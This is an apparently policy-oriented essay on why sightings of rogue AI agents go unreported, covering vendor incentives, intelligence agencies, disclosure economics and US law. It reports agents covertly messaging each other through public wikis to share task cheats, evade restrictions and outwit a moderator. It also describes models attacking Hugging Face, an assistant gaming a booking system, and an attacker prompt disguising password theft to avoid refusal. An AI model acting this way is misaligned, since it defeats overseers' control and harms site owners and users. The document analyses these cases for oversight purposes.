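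The case that got the most attention came from Symantec, which published a report by Priti More and Susmit Yenkar on 21 October 2026. It described an agent that searched the internet for unprotected AI models and used them to plan break-ins. The agent's operators mistook Symantec's decoy for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). The prompt came with about 74 tools for tasks like breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling hijacked machines. It instructed the model to install cryptocurrency miners and to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. It also described password theft as ordinary development work so that a commercial model would not refuse.

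A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a script. The script installed software for mining Monero and seemed meant for camera servers.

The operators built this agent, chose its goal and told it to work alone, and the model was supposed to choose the individual steps. It was therefore a criminal tool that did what its operators wanted, not a rogue agent. The operators called its unsupervised setting "Skynet" mode, and TechRadar picked up the name and called the agent rogue in its headline, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) points out that the decoy never ran any of the tools. The prompt is good evidence of what the operators intended, but it can't show how many break-ins the agent achieved.

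A self-sustaining agent that hijacked model servers could connect to the same kind of decoy, and its messages would be the best evidence yet of such an agent. But they might not show that it was running without human control. If the police arrested the operators in the Symantec case and the agent kept running on hijacked machines, it would send the same prompt as before, and an analyst would reasonably conclude that someone was still in charge. The analyst would need to notice an absence, such as several weeks without a new order from a person, and a decoy that received only one request could not reveal that. An agent that ran its own copy of a model would send the decoy nothing.

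### Which findings become public

Security companies publish research partly to win customers, and being first to report a new kind of threat gets a company into the news. ESET's post about PromptLock was more careful than the coverage it received, but the phrase that spread was "first known AI-powered ransomware". The incentive also affects which cases get published, because a company has little commercial reason to write about an intruder that its product missed. In its post on the Hugging Face attack, Elastic matched each stage to detection rules in its own product that customers "can enable today". The post is useful, and Elastic says openly that the rules may not cover everything.

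A rogue agent would be a valuable discovery, so a company that was sure it had found one would probably want to announce it. A false claim would do some damage to the company's credibility, but ESET's experience suggests that the damage is small if the technical analysis holds up.

Other incentives discourage reporting. Incident responders usually promise their clients confidentiality, and the details that would let outsiders check a claim about an agent may also identify the victim. Symantec says it has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, most of them in September. Its account of the break-in at the retailer does not name the victim.

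A company may also delay reporting so that it can keep watching, since an attacker who reads about a decoy can avoid it. Pasquini and colleagues note that any deception loses value once it is public. Symantec captured the model-hijacking prompt in the summer and published its report in late October. The delay may only reflect the time the analysis took, but the decoy kept collecting requests in the meantime and had received more than 127,000 in total by the time the report came out.

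When companies do share what they find, the standard vocabulary can leave out the fact that an AI ran the attack on its own. Analysts describe attacks with ATT&CK, a catalogue that gives each hacking technique a number. Anthropic's *Attack Navigator* reports that all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity fitted the catalogue's categories, but that the catalogue has no number for an AI that runs an attack without human intervention. A company that received only the numbers would see a stolen password and a copied database, just as it would if a human had run the attack.

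The victim has the best evidence, because its logs cover the whole attack and it knows what normal activity looks like on its machines. But that evidence can be hard to analyse. The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first tried refused to process logs full of attack commands, so it switched to running the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. A small firm without such computers would have to hire specialists, and once its systems were working again, it might see no reason to pay them to find out whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

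Victims also have the least to gain from publicity. A retailer that announces an attack by a rogue agent tells its customers that its systems were breached, whereas a security company that announces one advertises its skill. Hugging Face was unusual because many of its users build AI models and would want to know about an attack by one. Most victims can describe the attack as a "security incident" without mentioning an agent, even if their own investigators suspect one.

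## What intelligence agencies might know, and when they would say so

An intelligence agency might learn of an attack that a company has hidden from its customers. Signals intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, intercept foreign communications and break into foreign computers. They don't need permission from the host or laboratory whose records they read, so they might see agents that no company would report.

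### What agencies can collect

There is no public evidence that any agency has found a rogue agent, but agencies have had the kinds of access they would need to find one. The left column of the table is documented, and the right column is inference.

| Documented access | What the same access might show of a rogue agent |
|---|---|
| GCHQ copied traffic from fibre-optic cables that land in Britain | Which servers the agent contacts and when, though encryption would usually hide the content |
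| Dutch intelligence worked inside the network of a Russian state hacking group | The agent's instructions and commands, even on a host that ignores official requests |
| The NSA broke into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company | Internal alerts and test logs at another country's AI laboratory |
| The NSA copied material that other states' hackers had stolen | An agent that a rival agency had noticed first |

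Dutch agents got into the Russian group's network in 2014 and warned the Americans while the group was attacking the US State Department. The public learned of the operation only in January 2018, more than three years later, from the newspaper de Volkskrant. The other three operations became public through documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

Even with this access, an agency might not recognise an AI agent. Analysts usually search intercepted traffic for something they already know, such as an email address, so an agent that nobody has reported would be hard to find. Agencies also don't keep the traffic for long. According to the leaked documents, GCHQ kept the content for about three days and the records of who had contacted whom for about 30 days.

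Agencies also look mostly abroad. The NSA generally needs a court order to target anyone in the United States, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company. The NSA would probably have been better placed to notice if the same thing had happened at a Chinese laboratory. No public evidence shows that American agencies have gained access to one, but after the Huawei operation it would be surprising if they weren't trying.

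### Why an agency might keep a sighting secret

Suppose the NSA found a self-sustaining agent in a third country, running a model stolen from a Chinese laboratory. An announcement might reveal how the NSA knew, and the laboratory or the host could then cut off the agency's access. If the NSA stayed quiet, it could keep studying the model and perhaps copy it. Officials might also worry about public alarm, or about embarrassment if the model turned out to be American.

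On the other hand, a warning would help companies protect themselves. An announcement could also discredit China or win support for a policy such as tighter limits on chip exports. Agencies have weighed most of these considerations before, when deciding what to do about software flaws.

### How the US government decides whether to reveal a software flaw

An agency that discovers an unknown flaw can tell the software's maker, which will fix it, or keep the flaw as a way into foreign computers. The US procedure for deciding is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. A version had existed since about 2010. Calls for more openness grew after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's own hacking tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*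 (2017). The government then published the rules, which work as follows:

1. An agency finds a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known. It sends the process's secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to release or withhold the information.
2. The secretariat tells the other participating agencies within one business day and asks whether the flaw affects their work.
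3. Agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If any object, specialists from the agencies meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If they find none, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, on which ten departments and agencies sit, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA. The board meets monthly and votes if it can't reach consensus.
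5. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council, which advises the president.
6. If the decision is to release, the government tries to inform the maker within seven business days. If it is to withhold, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing a security flaw unless the government can show an overriding interest in using it. Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, defended this exception by arguing that some dangerous adversaries might otherwise go "undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). This is a serious argument, but outsiders can't test it because agencies keep their successes secret.

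The NSA itself is the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. This is awkward because the NSA probably has more to gain from withheld flaws than any other agency. Still, the process sometimes reverses earlier decisions. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had already considered in earlier years. It did not publish how many it was still withholding.

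### Two flaws in Windows

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that former employees described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, many of whose owners had not installed the fix.

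In January 2020 the NSA announced a different flaw, which let an attacker forge the digital signatures that Windows uses to check where software comes from. The agency had reported the flaw privately to Microsoft and, for the first time, accepted public credit. Microsoft had seen no attacks using it. Outside researchers published working attacks within about two days, but a fix was already available.

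The NSA may have learned its lesson, but the 2020 flaw may also have been less useful to it and more dangerous to the American government's own computers. We can't tell from two cases whether the agency has changed, and we would not know about a flaw that it found in 2020 and still uses.

For rogue agents, the more worrying part of the EternalBlue case is how long the NSA kept the flaw secret. It had a strong reason to do so and no deadline for disclosure, and it told Microsoft only after losing control of the secret. An agency studying a foreign AI agent could be in the same position, except that the agent might spread without being stolen.

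### When governments disclose to influence others

The clearest case of disclosure as a strategy came before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 3 December 2021, twelve weeks beforehand, The Washington Post reported a US intelligence finding that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. American officials kept releasing more, including a claim in February that Russia planned to film a fake attack as a pretext. They refused reporters' requests for proof, to protect their sources.

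Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine proved the main US warning right, which shows that a government can release an accurate conclusion without revealing how it reached it. The US also warned that Russia planned to fake a film as a pretext for invading, but the film seems never to have appeared. The public can't tell whether the disclosure stopped the plan or there was no such plan. In 2003, the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the United Nations with similar confidence, and it was badly wrong.

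A dispute in November 2026 raised the same problem with AI. France blamed Iran for an October cyberattack on supermarket refrigerators, and its foreign minister promised to seek European sanctions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Vows Tough Response to Freezer Cyberattack Blamed on Iran* (2026). On 12 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the attackers had used a Chinese AI model. Yin's *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted a professor who complained that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. The newspaper is not neutral, but it seems to be right on this point. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) also described the claim as unsubstantiated.

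Bessent may have had good intelligence that he could not share, but the claim was also useful to him. A week later he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even if the claim was true, people were directing the attack, so it was not a sighting of a rogue agent.

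In September, the NSA (2026), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had already accused AI companies based in China of distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers) on an industrial scale. Two accusations are a small sample, but they suggest that the US government would more readily announce a rogue agent running on a Chinese model than one running on an American model. If so, the public would get a distorted picture of which models go rogue.

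### Whether a similar process exists for rogue AI

No government seems to have announced a process for deciding whether to reveal evidence of a rogue agent. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which the US government uses to decide whether to disclose unknown software flaws, would cover only part of the problem. OpenAI's agents, for example, exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, OpenAI's package server. If the NSA had seen a foreign laboratory's agents do this, it might have sent the flaw through the VEP and told Artifactory's maker, but it could have done so without mentioning that an AI had found the flaw. If an agent logged in with stolen passwords, the VEP wouldn't apply, because the agent would use no unknown flaw.

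American intelligence agencies also have a "duty to warn" people when they have credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The duty covers foreigners, and the United States cited it after warning Russia about a possible terrorist attack in March 2024. Vladimir Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail, and days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. So agencies sometimes warn a rival, at some risk to their sources. But the duty would not apply to an AI agent that was only stealing money or computing power.

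The VEP's deadlines, appeals and annual reviews could be adapted to evidence of rogue agents fairly easily, but protecting sources would be harder. A software flaw looks the same whoever found it, so the NSA can report one without revealing much about its methods. Records from inside a Chinese laboratory could have come from very few places, so releasing them could expose how the agency got them. An agency could instead publish only the server addresses an agent uses, or a description of how it attacks. Defenders could act on that, although they would have to trust the agency's claim that the attacker was an AI acting alone.

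### What agencies have said so far

The agencies' public statements have been cautious. On 22 June 2026, cybersecurity leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI models would transform hacking within months. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) urged executives to install software updates faster and replace old systems. Five of its six signatories work for signals intelligence agencies or their cybersecurity branches, but it cited no incident or evidence, secret or public. It discussed people who misuse AI, not agents that act on their own.

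The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence agency, addressed the subject more directly. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it published a notice about the attack. The notice described OpenAI's testing and the flaw the models had exploited. It cited no secret source and seems to contain nothing that the two companies had not already made public. The agency correctly stressed that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its normal safeguards for the test, and it may have done so partly to reassure readers.

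The Australian Signals Directorate's notice of 11 August relied on a news report from the day before. An Australian's AI assistant had reportedly altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The agency called this "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves its goal through a loophole its user would not want it to use. It referred readers to its May guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with the NSA, CISA and others.

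Both notices were therefore based on public information. They were written for a general audience that included small businesses, so the agency would probably have left out any secret evidence it had. Governments can be quick to disclose their own incidents when they choose to. The UK AI Security Institute, a civilian body, disclosed its agents' misconduct a week after discovering it, according to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026).

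The agencies' silence about self-sustaining AI agents is only slightly reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance such an agent exists. If it does, suppose there is a 30% chance that an agency has noticed it, and a 30% chance that an agency that noticed it has told the public by now. The agencies would then have a 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% chance of being silent even if the agent existed, so their silence would lower the probability that it exists only from 20% to about 18.5%.

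### The US and China channel

On 20 September 2026, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026)). The two governments agreed within a week. Each published a similar sentence about establishing a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)), but neither sentence defined an incident.

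The plan does seem to include rogue agents. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) describes an Axios interview in which Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents. He thought the Chinese government had not realised how powerful China's open-source models were, and that an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped to change its mind. The Chinese government may therefore have learned something about a Chinese model from an American company's records.

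On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan. It would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He did not say when it would start or how the alerts would work (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). After the leaders met in Shenzhen later that month, he emphasised their agreement on human control of military decisions. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the channel is running or that anyone has used it.

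The phrase "its own models" fits an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, but it is much less clear who should report an agent that runs a Chinese open-weight model on hijacked computers in Brazil. China's government might not know about the agent, and although the NSA might, reporting it through the channel would reveal to China what the NSA can see.

Rivalry is another obstacle. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other, which makes strong joint action very difficult. Alerting the other country to a runaway agent is a smaller step, and could prevent it from mistaking the agent for a deliberate attack. But an agreed channel for alerts is useful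 only if the other country answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

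## Why an observer might stay silent or speak

Intelligence agencies mostly keep quiet to protect their sources. A company that has seen a rogue agent, whether its own or someone else's, is more likely to worry about what the news would cost it. Suppose a firm cares only about money. Let D be the cost of disclosing an incident, H the cost of being caught hiding it, and q the chance that outsiders find out. Silence costs q × H on average, so the firm discloses when

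D < q × H

If, for example, disclosing an incident would cost a firm $50 million and being caught concealing it would cost $200 million, the firm discloses only when the chance of discovery is above 25% (50 ÷ 200). Being caught costs more because the firm pays for both the incident and the concealment.

| Illustrative case | Cost of disclosing | Cost of being caught hiding | The firm speaks if the chance of discovery is above |
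|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50m | $200m | 25% |
| A lawsuit costs $50m whether or not the firm disclosed | $100m | $250m | 40% |
| A lawsuit costs $50m only if the firm hid the incident | $50m | $250m | 20% |
| Candour saves the firm $20m | $30m | $200m | 15% |
| A GPU rental firm sees a customer's agent | $1m | $2m | 50% |

A penalty that falls equally on honest and secretive firms makes silence more attractive, because it brings the cost of disclosing proportionally closer to the cost of being caught staying silent. The last row covers a company that sees someone else's agent. Few people would blame a rental firm for failing to recognise one, so it risks little by saying nothing. But if publicity brings a security company customers, disclosure has a negative cost, and the company would speak even if there were no chance of its silence being discovered.

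### What changes the costs

The risk of lawsuits discourages companies from disclosing an incident, because victims then learn whom to sue. But legal action can also make hiding an incident much more expensive. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign confidentiality agreements and told the public a year later. It then paid $148 million to settle with US states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. The managers who decide whether to disclose may fear a conviction more than a settlement paid by the company.

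Customers may leave if a company announces an incident, but more may leave if they learn that it misled them. A planned share sale gives the company more reason to stay silent, because bad news lowers the price, but also more reason to speak, because investors who bought without hearing the news can sue. Insurance covers some of the legal and investigation costs of an incident. Insurers usually want to hear about it early, and often require the company to get their consent before it admits liability, so an insurer may know about an incident long before the public does.

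Lawyers also affect how much a firm writes down. Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, but an investigator's report may lose that protection if the company circulates it widely. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others, and found that lawyers often direct the investigation of a cyberattack and sometimes tell the investigators not to write a final report. This advice is reasonable for a client who expects a lawsuit, but it leaves the firm with a poorer record of the attack and makes it less likely that anyone will discover what happened.

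### How often firms hide ordinary cyberattacks

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares cyber-attacks that listed companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came out, and by about 0.7% after a voluntary disclosure.

The gap between the two price reactions partly reflects the severity of the withheld attacks. Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt the share price anyway. Putting those figures into the formula gives a threshold of about 19%, but that treats the whole gap as a penalty for hiding. From the two price reactions, they estimated that managers disclose when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. Investors'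 suspicion is not the same as the chance of getting caught, but the estimate suggests that many firms disclose only once silence no longer does much to protect the share price.

The study could not include attacks that nobody ever revealed. The FBI was able to see unreported attacks in 2022, when it broke into the network of the Hive ransomware gang and learned who the victims were. Only about 20% of them had reported the attack to law enforcement. Surveys also suggest that many breaches go unreported. In a 2023 survey by the security company Bitdefender, 42% of IT and security staff said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew they should report it. In its 2025 survey, 58% said so. Bitdefender sells security products and the answers are anonymous, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

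Outsiders probably hear about sightings of rogue agents even less often than about ransomware attacks. A ransomware victim at least knows that a crime has occurred, but a firm that suspects a rogue agent may be unsure what it saw.

### The German wiki

The clearest case of a developer keeping quiet about its own agents began in May 2026. OpenAI had apparently given some agents web research tasks and let them read the web but not post to it. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) explains that some old wiki programs accept edits through the kind of request that normally just fetches a page. The agents discovered this and began leaving each other messages on DseWiki, a mostly inactive German-language programming site.

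The agents made more than 15,000 edits, about 13,000 of them in the week from 16 June. They shared answers and ways to cheat on their tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. The site's moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and spent tens of hours over six weeks deleting pages one by one, according to Business Today (2026). On 19 June the agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup pages with names starting with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July.

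Researchers from the Nightingale Collective found the messages in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested OpenAI, and much of the activity in the server logs came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also showed visits from OpenAI, after which the agents' activity stopped abruptly. The researchers inferred that staff had found the messages and shut the agents down. If they were right, somebody at OpenAI knew by early July, about nine weeks before the public did.

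#### What OpenAI knew and said

Seetharaman and Satter first reported the incident on 4 September in the Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that some investigators wanted to examine the agents' activity more widely but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

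Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, described the Reuters story in stronger terms, writing that it said executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. The Reuters text describes resistance to a wider investigation. That is a different accusation and perhaps a more serious one, because a company that decides not to look for incidents cannot disclose them and cannot easily be caught hiding them.

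OpenAI denied to Reuters that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison called this denial quite narrow, and it leaves open whether anyone outside the legal team objected. The next day OpenAI published a longer statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full. In it, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), similar to cases it had already shared. It usually reported such findings in research publications, whereas it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident. It added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that arises in training, testing or use.

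This defence has some merit, because much of what the agents did was closer to spam than to hacking. One security researcher who saw evidence of tampering with the site did call it a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Even so, OpenAI did not need an industry standard to email the people whose site its agents had filled with spam. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said the company had not been in touch (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, 9 September).

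OpenAI did tell one outsider, the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If the report came before the Reuters story, OpenAI had told a regulator while saying nothing to the public or the site's host.

#### Whether hiding it made sense

Willison could not see why OpenAI would cover up something when the evidence was already on dozens of public websites. One possible answer, based on the formula, is that people can be unlikely to find evidence even when it is public. In June, hardly anyone was searching obscure wikis for AI agents, and the one person reading DseWiki closely, its moderator, seems to have taken the messages for spam.

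The Hugging Face attack changed that by giving researchers a reason to look. Once they had found one site, they could search for the same usernames and strings of text elsewhere. Within five days, different groups had counted between ten and 23 more sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. By 10 September, a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though the group had not linked most of its new finds to any company. Hiding an incident may therefore have gone from safe in June to quite risky by August, and OpenAI may not have noticed the change.

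Twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six incidents from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

### California's lawsuit and the other inquiries

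Officials had been asking about earlier incidents since the Hugging Face attack. On 3 August, a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing. The next day, 15 states demanded all of OpenAI's materials on any previous intrusion by its models, in a letter published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access. In a follow-up letter, he complained that OpenAI had not answered and that it had acknowledged earlier activity in a footnote. After the wiki story, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, demanded a list of every escape. His letter quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

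California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

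These are one side's allegations, and the complaint's opening account does not define "loss of control". The 80 cases could range from a serious break-in to an agent opening a forbidden web page. Still, OpenAI has publicly described far fewer than 80 incidents individually.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order, compensation for victims and $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. Each defendant's penalty would be $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and created a disclosure framework. It said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

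#### Does suing after a disclosure teach others to hide?

One argument against the lawsuit is that it may discourage other developers from disclosing attacks. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack itself, a day after discovering its role, and California has now used the attack against it. The formula supports this worry to the extent that California is punishing the attack itself, since an honest firm would also pay that part of the penalty. With the illustrative figures, each dollar that a lawsuit adds to the cost of disclosing makes the firm less willing to speak, unless the lawsuit also adds at least four dollars to the cost of being caught hiding.

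The complaint could also encourage disclosure. Much of it concerns misleading statements and withheld information, and penalties for those make only concealment more expensive. An investigation also makes discovery more likely, and the public learned of the 80 cases only because of this investigation. If subpoenas raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 30%, the expected cost of concealment would rise from $20 million to $60 million, and disclosing for $50 million would be cheaper.

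I think the second argument is stronger for incidents a firm has already recorded than for those it has yet to find. OpenAI could give California a number because someone had counted the incidents, whereas a developer that never searched its logs would have had no number to give. A lawsuit that punishes known incidents but ignores poor monitoring could therefore discourage developers from searching. California's complaint also attacks OpenAI's monitoring, which should reduce this problem.

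### Employees who speak

Every employee who knows about an incident makes it harder to hide. If each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider within a year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is about 4% with two employees and 33% with 20. With the starting figures in the table, the firm should disclose once 15 people know. At a large developer, more than 15 people could easily know, but at a bank or a small rental firm, perhaps only two would ever see the suspicious account.

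California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has protected some of these people since January 2026. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and must update them monthly on its investigation. The developer must not stop them from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act to the authorities.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, identifies several gaps in the Act. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors, outside auditors and most other staff. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who reported the wiki agents would have struggled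 to meet that test but might have argued that OpenAI had broken another part of the Act. The Act provides for lawyers' fees but does not spell out back pay or damages, which someone who expects to lose their job would probably care about most.

Other California laws still protect employees whom SB 53 omits, as Luskin acknowledges. A federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025 would go further by covering contractors and requiring only good faith. SB 53 and the federal bill both focus on people who work for AI companies, so they would do little for a technician at a GPU rental firm who found a customer's rogue agent.

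A protected report may also stay secret. Companies and employees can send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public cannot obtain them through records requests, according to CalMatters. SB 53 protects reports to managers and authorities, so it apparently would not have protected the people who spoke to Reuters. Yet OpenAI confirmed the incident because of the Reuters story and the researchers' findings.

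### Victims and the rewards of candour

A developer that stays silent about an incident can still be exposed if its victims report it. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent millions of requests to the foundation's servers. Januschewsky (2026), in *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten*, points out that the foundation, not OpenAI, discovered and reported this activity. The report came nearly three weeks after OpenAI launched its disclosure framework.

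Wikimedia has engineers who watch its traffic and a public that expects it to be open. Many of the smaller sites had neither, and several of their owners did not answer Reuters' messages. The chance of discovery therefore depends heavily on whom an agent harms, and a developer takes less risk by hiding an incident with a hobbyist's website than by hiding an attack on Hugging Face.

The benefit of disclosing is harder to measure. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led to demands for more detail. Within three days, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, now at a rival company, was asking for a detailed transcript, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The letters from Congress and the states followed in August. A firm that discloses may therefore have to keep disclosing, and it can't predict how burdensome that will be.

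On the other hand, Anthropic, Google and Meta also confirmed break-ins by their models, and OpenAI's complaint about being singled out suggests that California has not brought a similar case against any of the three. Their openness may have helped, but their incidents also seem to have been smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell how much difference openness made.

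## What the law lets companies tell others

A company that wants to report a rogue agent may still hesitate because its lawyers aren't sure the law allows it. Under American law, the answer depends partly on what the company shares. A cloud firm that emailed a customer's files to a newspaper would probably break federal law. If it sent only the customer's name and payment history, it would not break that law, but it might breach its contract with the customer.

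### Contents and records

The relevant law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which applies to companies that let the public send messages or that rent out storage or computing over a network. It therefore covers email providers and very probably cloud and GPU rental firms. The Act distinguishes the contents of communications from records about the customer. On a rented server, the contents would probably include an agent's instructions and the text it exchanges with its model. The records would include the name on the account, payments, hours of use and network addresses.

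| What the provider discloses | To a private party, such as another company or a journalist | To a US government body, such as the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
| Records | Yes | Only under an exception |

A cloud firm that suspected a rogue agent could therefore give the account's name and payment history to METR but not to the FBI. The Act is stricter about sharing with the government because Congress was mainly worried about the government. In 1976 the Supreme Court had ruled that the Constitution did not protect a customer's records once a bank held them, and the Act partly filled that gap, as the Department of Justice's *Sharing Cyberthreat Information Under 18 USC § 2702(a)(3)* (2014) explains.

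The Act counts only federal, state and local bodies in the United States as the government. Read literally, it would let an American cloud firm give records to Britain's AI Security Institute more easily than to California's Office of Emergency Services. A cautious lawyer would point out that the Act has a separate exception for orders from certain foreign governments, which would hardly be necessary if providers could give those governments records anyway.

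Most of the exceptions in the Act, which FindLaw reproduces, apply poorly to rogue agents. A provider can tell the government about an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury, but an agent that only steals money or computing power creates no such danger. A provider can also disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property. That would help a rental firm whose customer pays with stolen cards, but probably not one whose customer attacks somebody else. Finally, a provider can give police contents that it came across by accident and that seem to concern a crime. An engineer who saw an agent's instructions while repairing a disk could report them, but a firm that went looking for them could not rely on this exception.

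Investigators can also compel disclosure with a subpoena, court order or warrant. But they have to know what to ask for, often from a network address that a victim has given them. They won't ask about an agent that only the provider has noticed.

The Department of Justice wrote its 2014 paper because companies were unsure what they could tell the government, and it warned that "overly expansive views" of the ban could block useful reports. It concluded that providers may share combined figures that reveal nothing about a particular customer. A provider could report an unusual surge in one kind of traffic, or the file size of a malicious program, but not the total traffic to and from one customer's fixed address. This reading makes it easier to report a swarm of agents than a single one. A provider could tell the government that 300 new accounts had begun sending one another files of the same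 size, but the reading would not cover a suspicion about one account, because that is information about a particular customer.

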